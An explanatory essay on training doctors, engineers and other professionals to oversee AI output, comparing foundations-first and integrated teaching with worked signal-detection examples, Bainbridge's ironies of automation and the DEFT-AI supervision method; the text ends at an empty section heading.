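# Critical thinking before AI tools: how to train professionals who oversee automated systems

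## What overseers do, and what teaching judgement first would mean

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person checks the system's output and can accept, correct or reject it, or stop the system. Doctors, engineers, caseworkers and other professionals increasingly do this, and European Union law requires it for high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

People disagree about how to prepare professionals for this work. The foundations-first view is that they should acquire domain expertise and critical judgement before they use AI tools. Domain expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the field the output is about, such as radiology or contract law. The integrated view is that they should learn tools and judgement together, under supervision. The design-first view is that good oversight depends more on the interfaces, time and authority overseers have than on what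 they learned in a classroom.

Critical thinking means analysing and weighing evidence and arguments to reach a reasoned judgement, though researchers dispute whether it is one general skill. "AI training" can mean either tool training or AI literacy. Tool training teaches people to operate a particular system, including how to prompt it and fit it into the day's work. AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, how they fail and how to evaluate their output. A radiologist can know how to operate a tool without knowing which patients it tends to get wrong. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye doctors and airline safety staff, calls for clinicians to have both operating skill and AI literacy.

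### One head scan

A patient in an emergency department has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the scan, highlights regions that might be fresh bleeding and gives a probability score. A radiologist looks at the highlights and the images and has to decide fairly quickly what the scan shows.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this case to break oversight into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. The radiologist notices that the software has marked something harmless or missed a real bleed. She judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the software, and changes the report it drafted.

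These steps can each fail for different reasons. To monitor well, she needs the relevant information on the screen, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, the skill, the willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time she has. Training can plausibly improve noticing, interpretation and skill, but it can't put missing information on the screen or give her more time. Much of the argument for the design-first view starts from these limits.

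She isn't the only overseer. A senior radiologist may audit her decisions, and a clinical safety officer may monitor whether the software's performance drifts over months. Those jobs require other knowledge, some of it technical. The dispute about training mostly concerns the person who judges each individual output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so having someone sit in front of the output is not enough. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

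The radiologist can err through overreliance, by accepting output that is wrong, or through underreliance, by rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe what she does, not how she feels about the software, a distinction that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws carefully. She can distrust the software and still sign its report at three in the morning because the queue is long.

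Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes two common forms. In an error of omission, a radiologist misses a bleed because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, she correctly reads a scan as clean, then changes her mind because of the software's mark.

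Discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, is the skill that protects against both overreliance and underreliance. It differs from a general readiness to accept or reject output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that many studies count only how often people agree with the machine, which does not show whether they used good judgement or simply complied.

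### Catching errors, or just rejecting more

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and three reviewers check all 100.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 80 | 1.0 |
| B | about 13 | 20 | 73 | about 1.0 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 86 | 1.8 |

Suppose B is A after a course full of alarming stories about AI mistakes, and C is A after a course that teaches people to spot them. If the organisers count only caught errors, the courses look about equally good, because the first raises the count from 8 to 13 and the second from 8 to 14. But B caught more errors by rejecting more outputs overall, including 12 more good ones than A did. A reviewer who rejected all 100 outputs would catch every error without using any judgement.

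Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates the two things. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to this kind of work. The idea is that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever falls above it. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two groups:

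d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Reviewer A rejects 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, which gives −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. Reviewer B rejects 65% and 25%, which gives 0.39 − (−0.67), again about 1.0 (the small excess comes from rounding to whole outputs). Reviewer C rejects 70% and 10%, which gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8.

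So B has moved the line, while for C the two groups have moved apart. A separate number, the response bias c, gives the position of the line. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and zero means no lean towards accepting or rejecting. It falls from 0.77 for A to 0.14 for B.

Using the share of correct decisions doesn't fix the simple approach. A gets 80 out of 100, the same score a reviewer would get by approving everything unread, although A has some ability to tell good from bad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from memory research, in which one person scores 84% and another 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0. It also describes testing people on items of only one type as a mistake that is still surprisingly common. A final exam made up entirely of wrong AI outputs would have this flaw, because a student could get full marks by rejecting everything.

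B's suspicion can still be reasonable. B catches 5 more errors than A but makes 12 more needless rejections. That is better overall if a missed error does more than 2.4 times the harm of a needless rejection, as it surely does when the patient has a brain bleed. But a hospital can get the same effect by telling staff to be more careful, so it shouldn't mistake the result for better judgement.

The measure has limits. The simple formula assumes that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. With only twenty wrong outputs, a gap like the one between A and C could arise by chance. The measure also needs outputs that are plainly right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

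Real people often discriminate worse than A does. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from detecting skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's own answer, the person adopted its advice 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of roughly 0.4, but they cover only disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. (The paper counts following correct advice as a "hit", while the formula above counts rejecting wrong output, but d′ is the same either way.) People also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so a course that only made them more suspicious would have worsened their more common error.

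### Bainbridge's ironies

If an overseer needs discrimination, the next question is where it comes from. The classic worry about this predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses control rooms in process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that engineers automate the normal running of a plant and leave a human operator to watch it and take over when something goes wrong, but the operator's skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes the plant's output smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, so the output swings above and below the target. After a long spell of watching, a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also demands more skill than usual, because the plant is already malfunctioning.

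Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that people taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises would probably understand little of it and remember less. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

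Bainbridge backs this argument with scattered studies of operators and ran no experiment of her own. The argument also applies imperfectly to the head scan. A plant operator may watch a steady process for weeks, whereas the radiologist gets a new scan every few minutes. She loses practice only to the extent that she lets the software examine the scans for her. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to Bainbridge's paper three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* and looked for the same ironies in three areas that depend on complex technology.

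Educators who want to teach foundations first can cite Bainbridge, but her paper doesn't settle the matter in their favour. She recommended that operators take manual control for part of each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Both remedies maintain a skill while people work with automation, and neither requires them to learn it beforehand. Training can't resolve some of the ironies she described. She noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. She also saw no way for operators to check, one by one, the decisions of a computer that a company installed because it decides better than they do.

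### Trainees and veterans

Bainbridge's two generations of operators correspond to two problems, deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the task, and never-skilling is failing to acquire it because a machine did the task during training. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* associates deskilling with experienced physicians and never-skilling with trainees and juniors. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which clinicians carry the machine's errors into their own later reasoning.

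A radiologist with twenty years of practice has already had her domain education first, and nobody can reorder her training. Her employer can still decide how to keep her skill in use, and whether she should spend her next free afternoon on AI literacy, the new tool or reading scans without it. Ong and colleagues therefore propose a minimum amount of work without AI support for practising clinicians, much as pilots keep up their manual flying, and restructuring the training itself for trainees.

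The groups overlap more than job titles suggest. Greengrass points out that a clinician's vulnerability to error changes with fatigue, workload and familiarity with the case, so a specialist facing a rare presentation may be in something like a beginner's position. People with more experience in the field may also know less about the tool. *Deskilling dilemma* observes that medical trainees often know the technology better than the faculty who supervise them.

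The distinction also matters for reading the research, because most of its findings are about people who were never going to become experts in the task. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 2 used people with experience of the field or of AI.

### Three meanings of "first"

"Judgement first" sounds like one proposal, but people could mean at least three things by it.

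Teaching judgement first can mean withholding the tool until trainees have shown competence without it. Ong and colleagues tentatively suggest this for AI in clinical care. This approach requires a test and a pass mark, so someone has to decide how much unaided skill is enough. The institution must also be able to control access, which is easier with a hospital's scan-reading software than with a chatbot on a student's phone.

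Teaching judgement first can also mean giving it more teaching hours than tools, even if both start in the first week. This is a claim about how to divide teaching time, and a supporter of the integrated view could accept it without changing their mind about anything else.

The last meaning concerns the order of steps within each task. The radiologist reads the scan and commits to an answer before seeing the software's answer. Experimenters call this a sequential protocol, as opposed to a concurrent one, in which the advice is there from the start. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the sequential protocol.

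A training programme can adopt any of these without the others. One hospital might keep AI away from its trainees for three years, then let qualified staff see the software's marks before they look at the scan. Another might give trainees the tool on day one but make them record their own reading before it shows them anything. If the second hospital's rule works, we would still know very little about whether the first hospital's three-year delay does. The second hospital's rule also applies as easily to veterans as to trainees, and the software can enforce it by hiding its marks until the radiologist has typed something in, so the rule is as much interface design as teaching.

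## The case for teaching foundations before tools

Supporters of teaching foundations first reason that people can check an answer only by comparing it with something else. Suppose a dental student asks a chatbot about a shadow on an X-ray and gets a fluent but wrong answer. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, argues that a learner without foundational knowledge has no independent reference to test such an answer against, and so is especially vulnerable to the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce.

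The full argument has four premises:

1. Checking an output requires a standard that doesn't come from the output.
2. That standard comes from knowledge of the field and from practice at doing the work unaided.
3. Using AI tools early displaces that practice.
4. Skill with particular tools dates quickly, while judgement lasts.

If they all hold, a course should build knowledge and unaided skill before it gives much time to tools.

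### Why a checker needs knowledge

Checking an output requires, almost by definition, a standard independent of it. A reviewer who knows only the output can notice that it contradicts itself, but will miss a wrong answer that is consistent.

Reviewers can sometimes check work against an outside standard, though. A lawyer can look up a citation in a database, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests. How much checking depends on the reviewer's own knowledge probably varies with the kind of error. Kapur (2026), in the Times Higher Education article *AI makes foundational knowledge more important than ever*, gives examples of errors that are hard to look up. A law student has to judge whether the argument in an AI-drafted memo would survive in court, and a medical student has to spot a dangerous omission in a summary of a patient's history. To look for an omission, a reviewer first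 has to suspect that something is missing.

Kapur, a professor of learning sciences at ETH Zurich, concludes that AI makes foundational knowledge more valuable. Plausible answers now arrive faster than people can check them, so shallow knowledge has become more dangerous. He adds that asking AI good questions depends on what a person already knows.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *Don't let AI steal your first thought* that when junior doctors use AI, its reasoning depends entirely on the information they chose to enter. Nguyen cites an American study of about 42.6 million emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A doctor who can't think of those other causes may not ask the questions that would reveal them, so the AI would be missing that information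 too.

Some of Kapur's evidence supports his conclusion poorly. He mentions courts that sanctioned lawyers for filing false AI-generated citations, and studies in which access to a language model did not automatically improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But these lawyers and physicians had already qualified. The lawyers presumably knew that they could cite only real cases but didn't apply that standard, and more legal education wouldn't obviously have fixed that.

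### What early tool use displaces

Nguyen describes a trainee who asks an AI tool for the most likely diagnoses in a confusing patient record before writing any assessment. The list may well be correct, but a trainee who does this every time gets no practice at coming up with diagnoses, only at comparing and editing them.

Robert Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, an interview from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he says that typing his own notes sometimes made him realise he had forgotten to ask the patient something. Software that writes the note removes that prompt, which may not matter much to him but could matter to a student who is still learning what to ask.

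Experimenters can test whether early use of AI displaces practice by taking the AI away and seeing what people can still do. The answer may depend on how the tool works. Wachter would prefer tools that make trainees give their own answer and then criticise it. If those tools preserve the practice, the objection applies to software that hands over answers, not to AI in general.

### Do tool skills date?

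The Hybrid Horizons newsletter essay *Teach Judgement, Not Prompts* contrasts skills that "update" with capabilities that "compound". Knowledge of a platform, or of how to prompt it, loses its value when the software changes. Judgement, synthesis and the habit of asking for evidence grow with use and carry over to the next tool.

The essay cites no studies. Its claim that tools change faster than curricula can track is plausible for menus and prompting tricks. It also applies the claim to most programming languages, which is hard to believe because universities have taught some of the same languages for decades. The essay describes the ages of 18 to 25 as a sensitive period for forming habits of thought, but gives no evidence. If that were true, it would be a strong reason to teach judgement early, but it would be less useful to a hospital training forty-year-old staff.

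The premise also applies much better to tool training than to AI literacy. A radiologist will have to learn new controls when the hospital changes supplier, but the knowledge that software can be wrong even when it reports high confidence should last. Hybrid Horizons accepts this and includes a clear mental model of what AI systems are in its proposed curriculum.

Quinn cites a survey of 508 dental students that gives the premise some indirect support. About 67% said they were familiar with generic AI tools, but only 35% said they understood AI's applications in dentistry. If students pick up the general tools by themselves, a dental school has less reason to teach them. However, these students lacked knowledge of AI in their own field, and teaching more anatomy wouldn't supply that.

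### A programming classroom

Mustafa Mısır, who teaches computer science at Duke Kunshan University in China, tries to turn the argument into course design in his report *Foundations Before Tools* (March 2026). The previous summer, he taught a four-day introduction to programming to about 100 students, most of whom had never programmed. Almost all of them took any programming question to AI before trying the problem, asking a classmate or raising a hand. He didn't think this was necessarily laziness, since the tool is quick and helpful, but he wondered how students with no foundation would learn to judge whether an answer made sense.

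His principle is to "verify foundational knowledge before permitting tool use", much as children learn to multiply by hand before they get a calculator. He made several changes to his courses:

- Beginners solve problems on paper first, often in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program's steps).
- He suggests that they start in a plain text editor such as Notepad, because professional programming software fixes syntax and completes code for them.
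- With their homework they submit an explanation of their design and of when and why their code may fail.
- Pairs of students meet every week for 30 to 60 minutes to go over the material, and each student then reports at least one misconception that the meeting corrected.
- In project meetings for the database and machine learning courses, students explain why they chose an algorithm and point to the code that meets a given requirement.
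- Exams are on paper, without AI.

Asking students when their code may fail comes closest to training for oversight, because it makes them look for errors in something that appears to work.

Mısır changed the tasks because he saw students using AI where his syllabuses didn't allow it. The new tasks don't fully prevent this either, since a student can ask a chatbot for pseudocode at home and copy it onto paper. He really controls only the exam and the face-to-face questioning, so he can check what students know more reliably than he can keep them from using AI.

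He doesn't withhold AI from everything. Students in his database course may use it to design a user interface or generate synthetic data, while they have to decide the structure of the database themselves. He has also planned a four-day course in which students design algorithms with language models and diagnose the models' failures, and he writes that teaching people to work with AI is more valuable than teaching them to work without it. That sounds like the integrated view, but he can say it consistently if he thinks foundations are what make working with AI possible. (A note on the first page discloses that he prepared the report itself with AI, from his own material, which his principle allows.)

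Mısır reports no test results, so nobody can tell whether his changes worked. He observed that the 100 beginners turned to AI, but this doesn't show that they learned less. A four-day course may also have left them little time to struggle with a problem.

### Who would withhold the tools

Mısır's principle implies a requirement that students must meet before they get the tools. Quinn also proposes requirements, as milestones that dental students reach without AI. Early in their training, they would interpret X-rays, make diagnoses and justify treatment plans unaided, and take written and oral exams with AI switched off. He would still let them use AI as a study aid, provided it doesn't do the reasoning for them. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026), Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore similarly says that students must demonstrate independent reasoning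 before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors.

Nguyen's less drastic proposal is that the doctor form a first view of each case before the AI challenges it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, an article on medical training, suggests much the same order.

In *AI and the Future of Pedagogy*, a 2025 white paper for the publisher Sage, Tom Chatfield fears that students will use AI to complete assignments and so never gain the discernment, domain expertise and habits of verification they need to use AI well. Chatfield, a philosopher of technology who writes critical thinking textbooks for Sage, still opposes making students learn these foundations before they use AI, because he thinks people can only become adept, critical users of information systems through guided use of the latest tools. He would teach prompt design as an exercise in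 precision, and have law students search online for invented citations and trace their consequences. In AACSB's *Elevating Human Insights in an Age of AI* (2025), a video from a business school accreditation body, he describes discussing a task with students with no technology in the room, then experimenting with AI and evaluating the results together.

Chatfield is also helping Sage develop an AI tutor based on his textbooks. It questions students about a topic such as deductive reasoning and doesn't let them move on until they have shown that they understand it. Students are therefore already working with AI when they have to meet this requirement. Twelve students at an early workshop gave the prototype an average rating of 7.6 out of 10 for effectiveness, which measures how much they liked it rather than what they learned.

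| Source | What comes first | What the foundation is |
|---|---|---|
| Mısır | Proof of basic knowledge | Programming logic |
| Quinn | Milestones reached without AI | Dental knowledge and reasoning |
| Liu, in Cottingham | Proof of independent reasoning | Clinical reasoning |
| Wachter, in AAMC | Competence without AI, and the trainee's own answer in each case | Mainly diagnostic reasoning |
| Nguyen | The doctor's own view of each case | Clinical reasoning |
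| Kapur | Knowledge, as a priority over prompting | The field, plus mathematics and philosophy |
| Chatfield | Judgement, as a priority, through guided AI use | Domain expertise and critical thinking |
| Hybrid Horizons | Judgement, as a priority over tool skills | General, transferable judgement |

The premises don't support all of these equally. If tool skills date quickly, that justifies spending fewer hours on them, or teaching them shortly before people need them, but not withholding the tools. The best argument for withholding them at first is that early use displaces practice. That argument works only if having trainees form their own answers before using the tool isn't enough to protect that practice. None of these authors compares the two arrangements.

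Chatfield disagrees with Quinn on a deeper point. He thinks excellence in any discipline is increasingly inseparable from the discerning use of technology. If he is right, nobody can finish the foundations and then add the tools, because using tools well is part of the foundation. Quinn, by contrast, thinks a school can identify a dentist's unaided competence and examine it separately.

### People who already have the foundation

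These authors write mostly about students, but Wachter extends the argument to working doctors. He believes professionals need to be "decent at the skill" without AI to be effective with it. He suggests hospitals might maintain that skill by periodically switching the tools off, or by programming them to sometimes prompt clinicians for their opinion before showing an answer.

In *AI made me a better doctor. It’s made medicine students worse*, Bedard, a physician, describes this contrast from her own practice. She feels confident in her mastery of what doctors do but less sure of keeping up with ever-changing facts, and AI helps her with that. She worries about what the same tools do to her students and residents. Her account fits the foundations-first view well, but it relies on one doctor's judgement of her own improvement, which could be wrong.

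Employers could test skills rather than rely on self-assessment. Ong and colleagues point out that most specialties stop measuring doctors' diagnostic performance after they pass their board exams. They cite the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade the images, as a rare exception. Without baseline measurements, a hospital can't tell whether its staff are losing the skills they need to check the software.

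### Knowledge of the field, or critical thinking?

One objection is that supporters of teaching foundations first disagree about what the foundations are. Quinn and Mısır mean knowledge and reasoning within a field. Hybrid Horizons defines them as general habits of thought that work on anything from Wikipedia to a chatbot. These definitions lead to different courses, since an hour spent teaching bone fractures can't also be spent teaching fallacies.

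Kapur replies that students need both "vertical" foundations in their own field and "horizontal" ones that support every field, above all mathematics and philosophy. Mathematics gets people used to probability and proof, and philosophy teaches them to ask what counts as evidence and whether a conclusion follows. Chatfield also wants both, and he doubts that students can have one without the other, since he regards the ability to monitor one's own thinking as inseparable from knowledge.

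Teaching foundations before tools is reasonable for a university that has three or four years, but a hospital with only two afternoons for training has to choose what to teach. Its choice should depend on whether general training in critical thinking carries over to reading scans, which researchers dispute. The case for teaching domain knowledge depends less on how that dispute is resolved, because the errors that Kapur and Quinn worry about are in law, medicine and dentistry.

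### How much is enough?

The other objection is harder to answer. Supporters of a gate describe its pass mark only loosely. Wachter says "decent", Ong and colleagues say "basic clinical competency", and Mısır says students can move to professional tools once their foundational skills are "secure".

Wachter favours teaching foundations, but he would leave out some of what is traditionally taught. He doesn't think medical students need to memorise the Krebs cycle (the chemical reactions by which cells release energy) or the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs. He does want them to remain expert in diagnosis, "at least for now".

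*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that trainee surgeons periodically work without AI. It also proposes that examiners assess four specific abilities: forming a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, noticing when a recommendation conflicts with the clinical findings, explaining why it may be wrong, and overriding it when necessary. Examiners would still have to decide how well a trainee must do each of these.

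Professions could also use their existing pass marks. Medical and dental schools decide every year who is competent enough to qualify, and they could hold the same exams with AI switched off. But these exams mostly test whether people can do the work themselves. Someone could be decent at reading scans unaided and still be poor at telling the software's correct readings from its incorrect ones.

A school could look for the threshold directly by giving trainees at several stages a mix of right and wrong outputs. The threshold would be the level of unaided skill beyond which their d′ stops improving much. It would change with the software, because once a system stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones take more skill to catch.

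Professions can set a rule before they have an exact answer. Ong and colleagues note that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and that other jurisdictions have their own requirements. The EU rule sets hours of practice rather than a level of skill, but it gives airlines a definite requirement to follow, and regulators can revise it.

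## The case for teaching tools and judgement together

Supporters of the integrated view would let trainees use AI early, without having to pass a threshold first. Trainees would work on real or realistic cases, with a supervisor who questions how they used the tool. Supporters argue that people learn how a system fails by using it, and that checking its output is itself practice in critical thinking. Many trainees already use the tools, so a delay may only mean that they use them unsupervised. Experienced staff already know the field and mostly lack knowledge of the tool.

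### Learning by taking part

Medical students join a ward team and present cases long before they could treat anyone alone. The theory behind this kind of teaching is situated learning, which Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger set out in a 1991 book. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* explains that, in their view, people learn by joining a "community of practice", a group who do the same work, and absorbing its ways of acting. Newcomers start with simple, low-risk tasks that the group needs, and take on more central ones as their skill grows. Lave and Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation". In *Situating learning in CoPs*, Lave cites craft apprentices in West Africa and Mayan midwives in Yucatán, who reach mastery without formal lessons.

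If professionals now work with AI, the theory suggests that trainees should learn to judge it as part of that work, not in a separate course. A trainee radiologist would read scans with the software early on, while a senior colleague checked every report.

But working near experts isn't enough if trainees can't watch what they do. The blogger Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* lists four successful apprenticeships from the book and one failure, that of supermarket meat cutters. The apprentices worked at a wrapping machine from which they couldn't see the experienced butchers cut. A trainee who spends her days approving AI drafts could similarly do useful work near experts without seeing how they think.

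### What students do when nobody teaches them

Xu, Speakman and colleagues surveyed 177 American medical students in late 2024 for *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (2026). Of the students, 88.7% had used ChatGPT, but only 31.6% had encountered AI teaching or AI use in their curriculum. Among the 157 users, 67 had asked it for possible diagnoses and 33 had used it to help write clinical notes. More than half of those 33 were in their first two years. Nearly half of the users said they cross-checked its answers half the time or less.

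In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, Hill uses these figures to argue that learners already have an AI curriculum, but their teachers don't provide it. Hill warns that if teachers don't show how they use AI, residents will use it anyway, badly and in private.

The survey probably overstates how common AI use is. Only 14 of 188 schools agreed to take part, and Xu and colleagues estimate a response rate of 2.3%, so students who liked ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond. In *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*, a survey of 167 students in Ontario, 78.9% used generative AI. But *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* reports only limited use among resident physicians in Japan. Even much lower rates would leave many trainees using AI unsupervised.

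The argument works best against rules that schools can't enforce, such as the ones Mısır's students ignored. Hospitals can control their own software, but they may not want to withhold AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, in which those who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the records system per eight hours of scheduled time. Residents saved 94 minutes, which a residency programme would find hard to turn down.

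Raka and colleagues also cite the precedent of electronic health records. When American hospitals adopted them, medical schools largely restricted students' access and didn't formalise training. Years later, a systematic review found critical gaps in what students and residents had learned about these systems, and the American Medical Association eventually called for structured training. Raka and colleagues admit the parallel is imperfect, but it suggests that withholding a tool can become an excuse for never teaching it.

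### What people learn from handling a tool

Raka and colleagues treat reviewing AI notes as a separate skill. In one exercise, a trainee sees a simulated patient while an AI scribe runs, then corrects a draft in which the teachers have planted errors. The errors start simple and become subtler. Later exercises mix cases that scribes handle well, such as one speaker with a straightforward problem, and cases they handle badly, such as several speakers or a rare condition. The trainee has to decide whether to use, edit or override each draft, so she can't do well by rejecting them all.

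She also estimates how accurate her review was and compares her estimate with how many errors she caught. This matters because people who use a tool learn only from the errors they notice, so to learn how it fails, they need someone to tell them what they missed. Scribes' most common error is leaving something out, according to a comparison that Raka and colleagues cite, and a doctor could sign such notes for a year without noticing the omissions.

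Checking AI output is practice in critical thinking, but it is a poor substitute for producing answers. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that when AI lists possible diagnoses, learners should use the patient's history and mental state to justify including or excluding each one. This takes reasoning but, as with Nguyen's trainee, editing a list gives little practice at making one. Raka and colleagues point to the "generation effect", the finding that people learn material better when they produce it than when they only review it. A good programme would therefore include both checking and producing answers.

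### DEFT-AI and a patient with chest pain

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) present the best-developed teaching method of this kind in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. They call critical thinking "foundational" but want supervisors to teach it while trainees use AI.

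*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary on the website HealthManagement.org, describes a method called DEFT-AI. It starts from an "AI interaction", a moment when a tool gives a judgement that the user can't trace and can trust only on faith. The supervisor uses that moment to teach, in five steps that give the method its name: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation.

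*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that shows how this could work, though Heslin wrote it for her own similar method, SEED. A 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sharp chest pain that changes with her position and gets worse when a student presses on her chest. Her ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal, and she has no worrying risk factors. The student wants to send her home and have a cardiologist see her later. The software in the records system rates her as "intermediate" risk and recommends admitting her for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle.

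1. Diagnosis. The supervisor first asks the student what he thinks is wrong and how he got there. He says the pain probably comes from the chest wall. Only then does she ask what information the software used and whether its answer changed his mind. It had processed the complaint "chest pain", so it may not have considered what he found when he examined her.
2. Evidence. She asks for evidence on both sides. The tenderness and the normal ECG make a heart attack less likely but don't rule it out. She also asks what he knows about the software's limitations and whether any evidence supports using it on patients like this one.
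3. Feedback. The student says what he thinks he missed. Perhaps he relied too heavily on one ECG, or dismissed the software without knowing what its risk categories meant. The supervisor then gives her own view.
4. Teaching. She fills the gaps they have found, in both medicine and AI literacy. Here she might explain what repeated troponin tests add to a single ECG, and how to look up what the software takes into account.
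5. AI recommendation. She tells him how to use such software from now on. For example, he might write down his own estimate of the risk first and discuss every disagreement with a senior doctor. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, a set of training slides for supervisors, add that she should decide whether he still needs supervision when he uses AI, and whether it should be direct or indirect.

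The first step gives the student some of the practice that Nguyen wants to protect, provided he formed a view before seeing the software's answer. The supervisor doesn't have to begin by deciding who was right. Heslin points out that a disagreement needn't mean either side made an error, since the software may lack context or have a lower risk tolerance than the student. In signal detection terms, the student and the software could be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but use different thresholds for calling a patient sick.

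Other teachers have taken up the method quickly. AAAAI (2026), the American allergists' society, recommends it for supervising fellows, and Raka and colleagues propose using it to discuss their simulations with trainees. Hill shortens it to three questions for ward rounds: what the trainee asked the AI, how they verified the answer, and how it changed their thinking.

None of this shows that teaching tools and judgement together works. DEFT-AI is a proposal in a review article, and Heslin and Raka and colleagues say that their frameworks still need testing. Research on supervised use is also limited. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study that followed medical students using AI under supervision, but the students reported the outcomes themselves.

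### Does AI literacy belong to a discipline?

The supervisor in this example taught AI literacy and cardiology in the same conversation. Some educators think AI literacy can only be taught alongside a subject. In *The Knowledge Asymmetry Problem*, Potkalitsky imagines two history students who ask a chatbot what caused the First World War. One has studied the period for weeks, so she notices when the answer oversimplifies and asks how the Balkans fitted into the alliance system. The other copies the answer into his notes. Potkalitsky argues that a general course on prompting wouldn't help the second student, because historians and mathematicians judge answers by different standards.

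If so, a hospital shouldn't expect much from an AI course that teaches clinicians and accounts staff together. Times Higher Education's *Why AI literacy must be discipline specific* similarly advises each teaching team to ask how AI affects the knowledge and judgement its programme develops.

Potkalitsky only partly supports the integrated view. He wants students to begin learning their discipline before they meet AI, although he doesn't ask for mastery. One of his readers replied that such a delay is unrealistic. The reader also thought that people may need a discipline in which to develop AI literacy, but don't start from nothing when they move to another field. The reader is probably right, since a doctor's general caution about fluent answers should carry over when she reads a contract, but she won't know which clauses a chatbot tends to miss.

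### Deciding when to use AI

Tim Dasey, in *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking* (2026), complains that AI literacy courses treat people as an audience for AI output when they also direct the work. He calls the missing part "critical doing", which includes breaking a job into parts, choosing which parts to give to AI, correcting the AI as it works, and deciding whether to use it at all. To decide whether AI should draft her messages to parents, a teacher has to think about what the messages are for, which she can't work out by checking a draft for mistakes.

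Dasey thinks these decisions matter at least as much as evaluating output, and will matter more as AI gets better at checking itself. He says he now rarely finds invented citations. He believes people develop judgement through varied experience, feedback and decisions with real consequences, not worksheets. If he is right, that is a good argument for the integrated view.

Abdulnour and colleagues teach one such decision. They distinguish "centaur" users, who give AI specific tasks and keep the critical decisions for themselves, from "cyborg" users, who work with it closely throughout a task. They recommend the centaur approach when risk or uncertainty is high, and the cyborg approach for well-defined, low-risk work.

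Dasey argues less convincingly that the human advantage is moving away from verification. He cites no studies for this, and rarer errors can be harder to catch because people get less practice. Many overseers also have little say in when to use AI. A caseworker whose agency automatically scores every application can't opt out, so most of her remaining work is evaluating the scores.

### Who supervises the supervisors?

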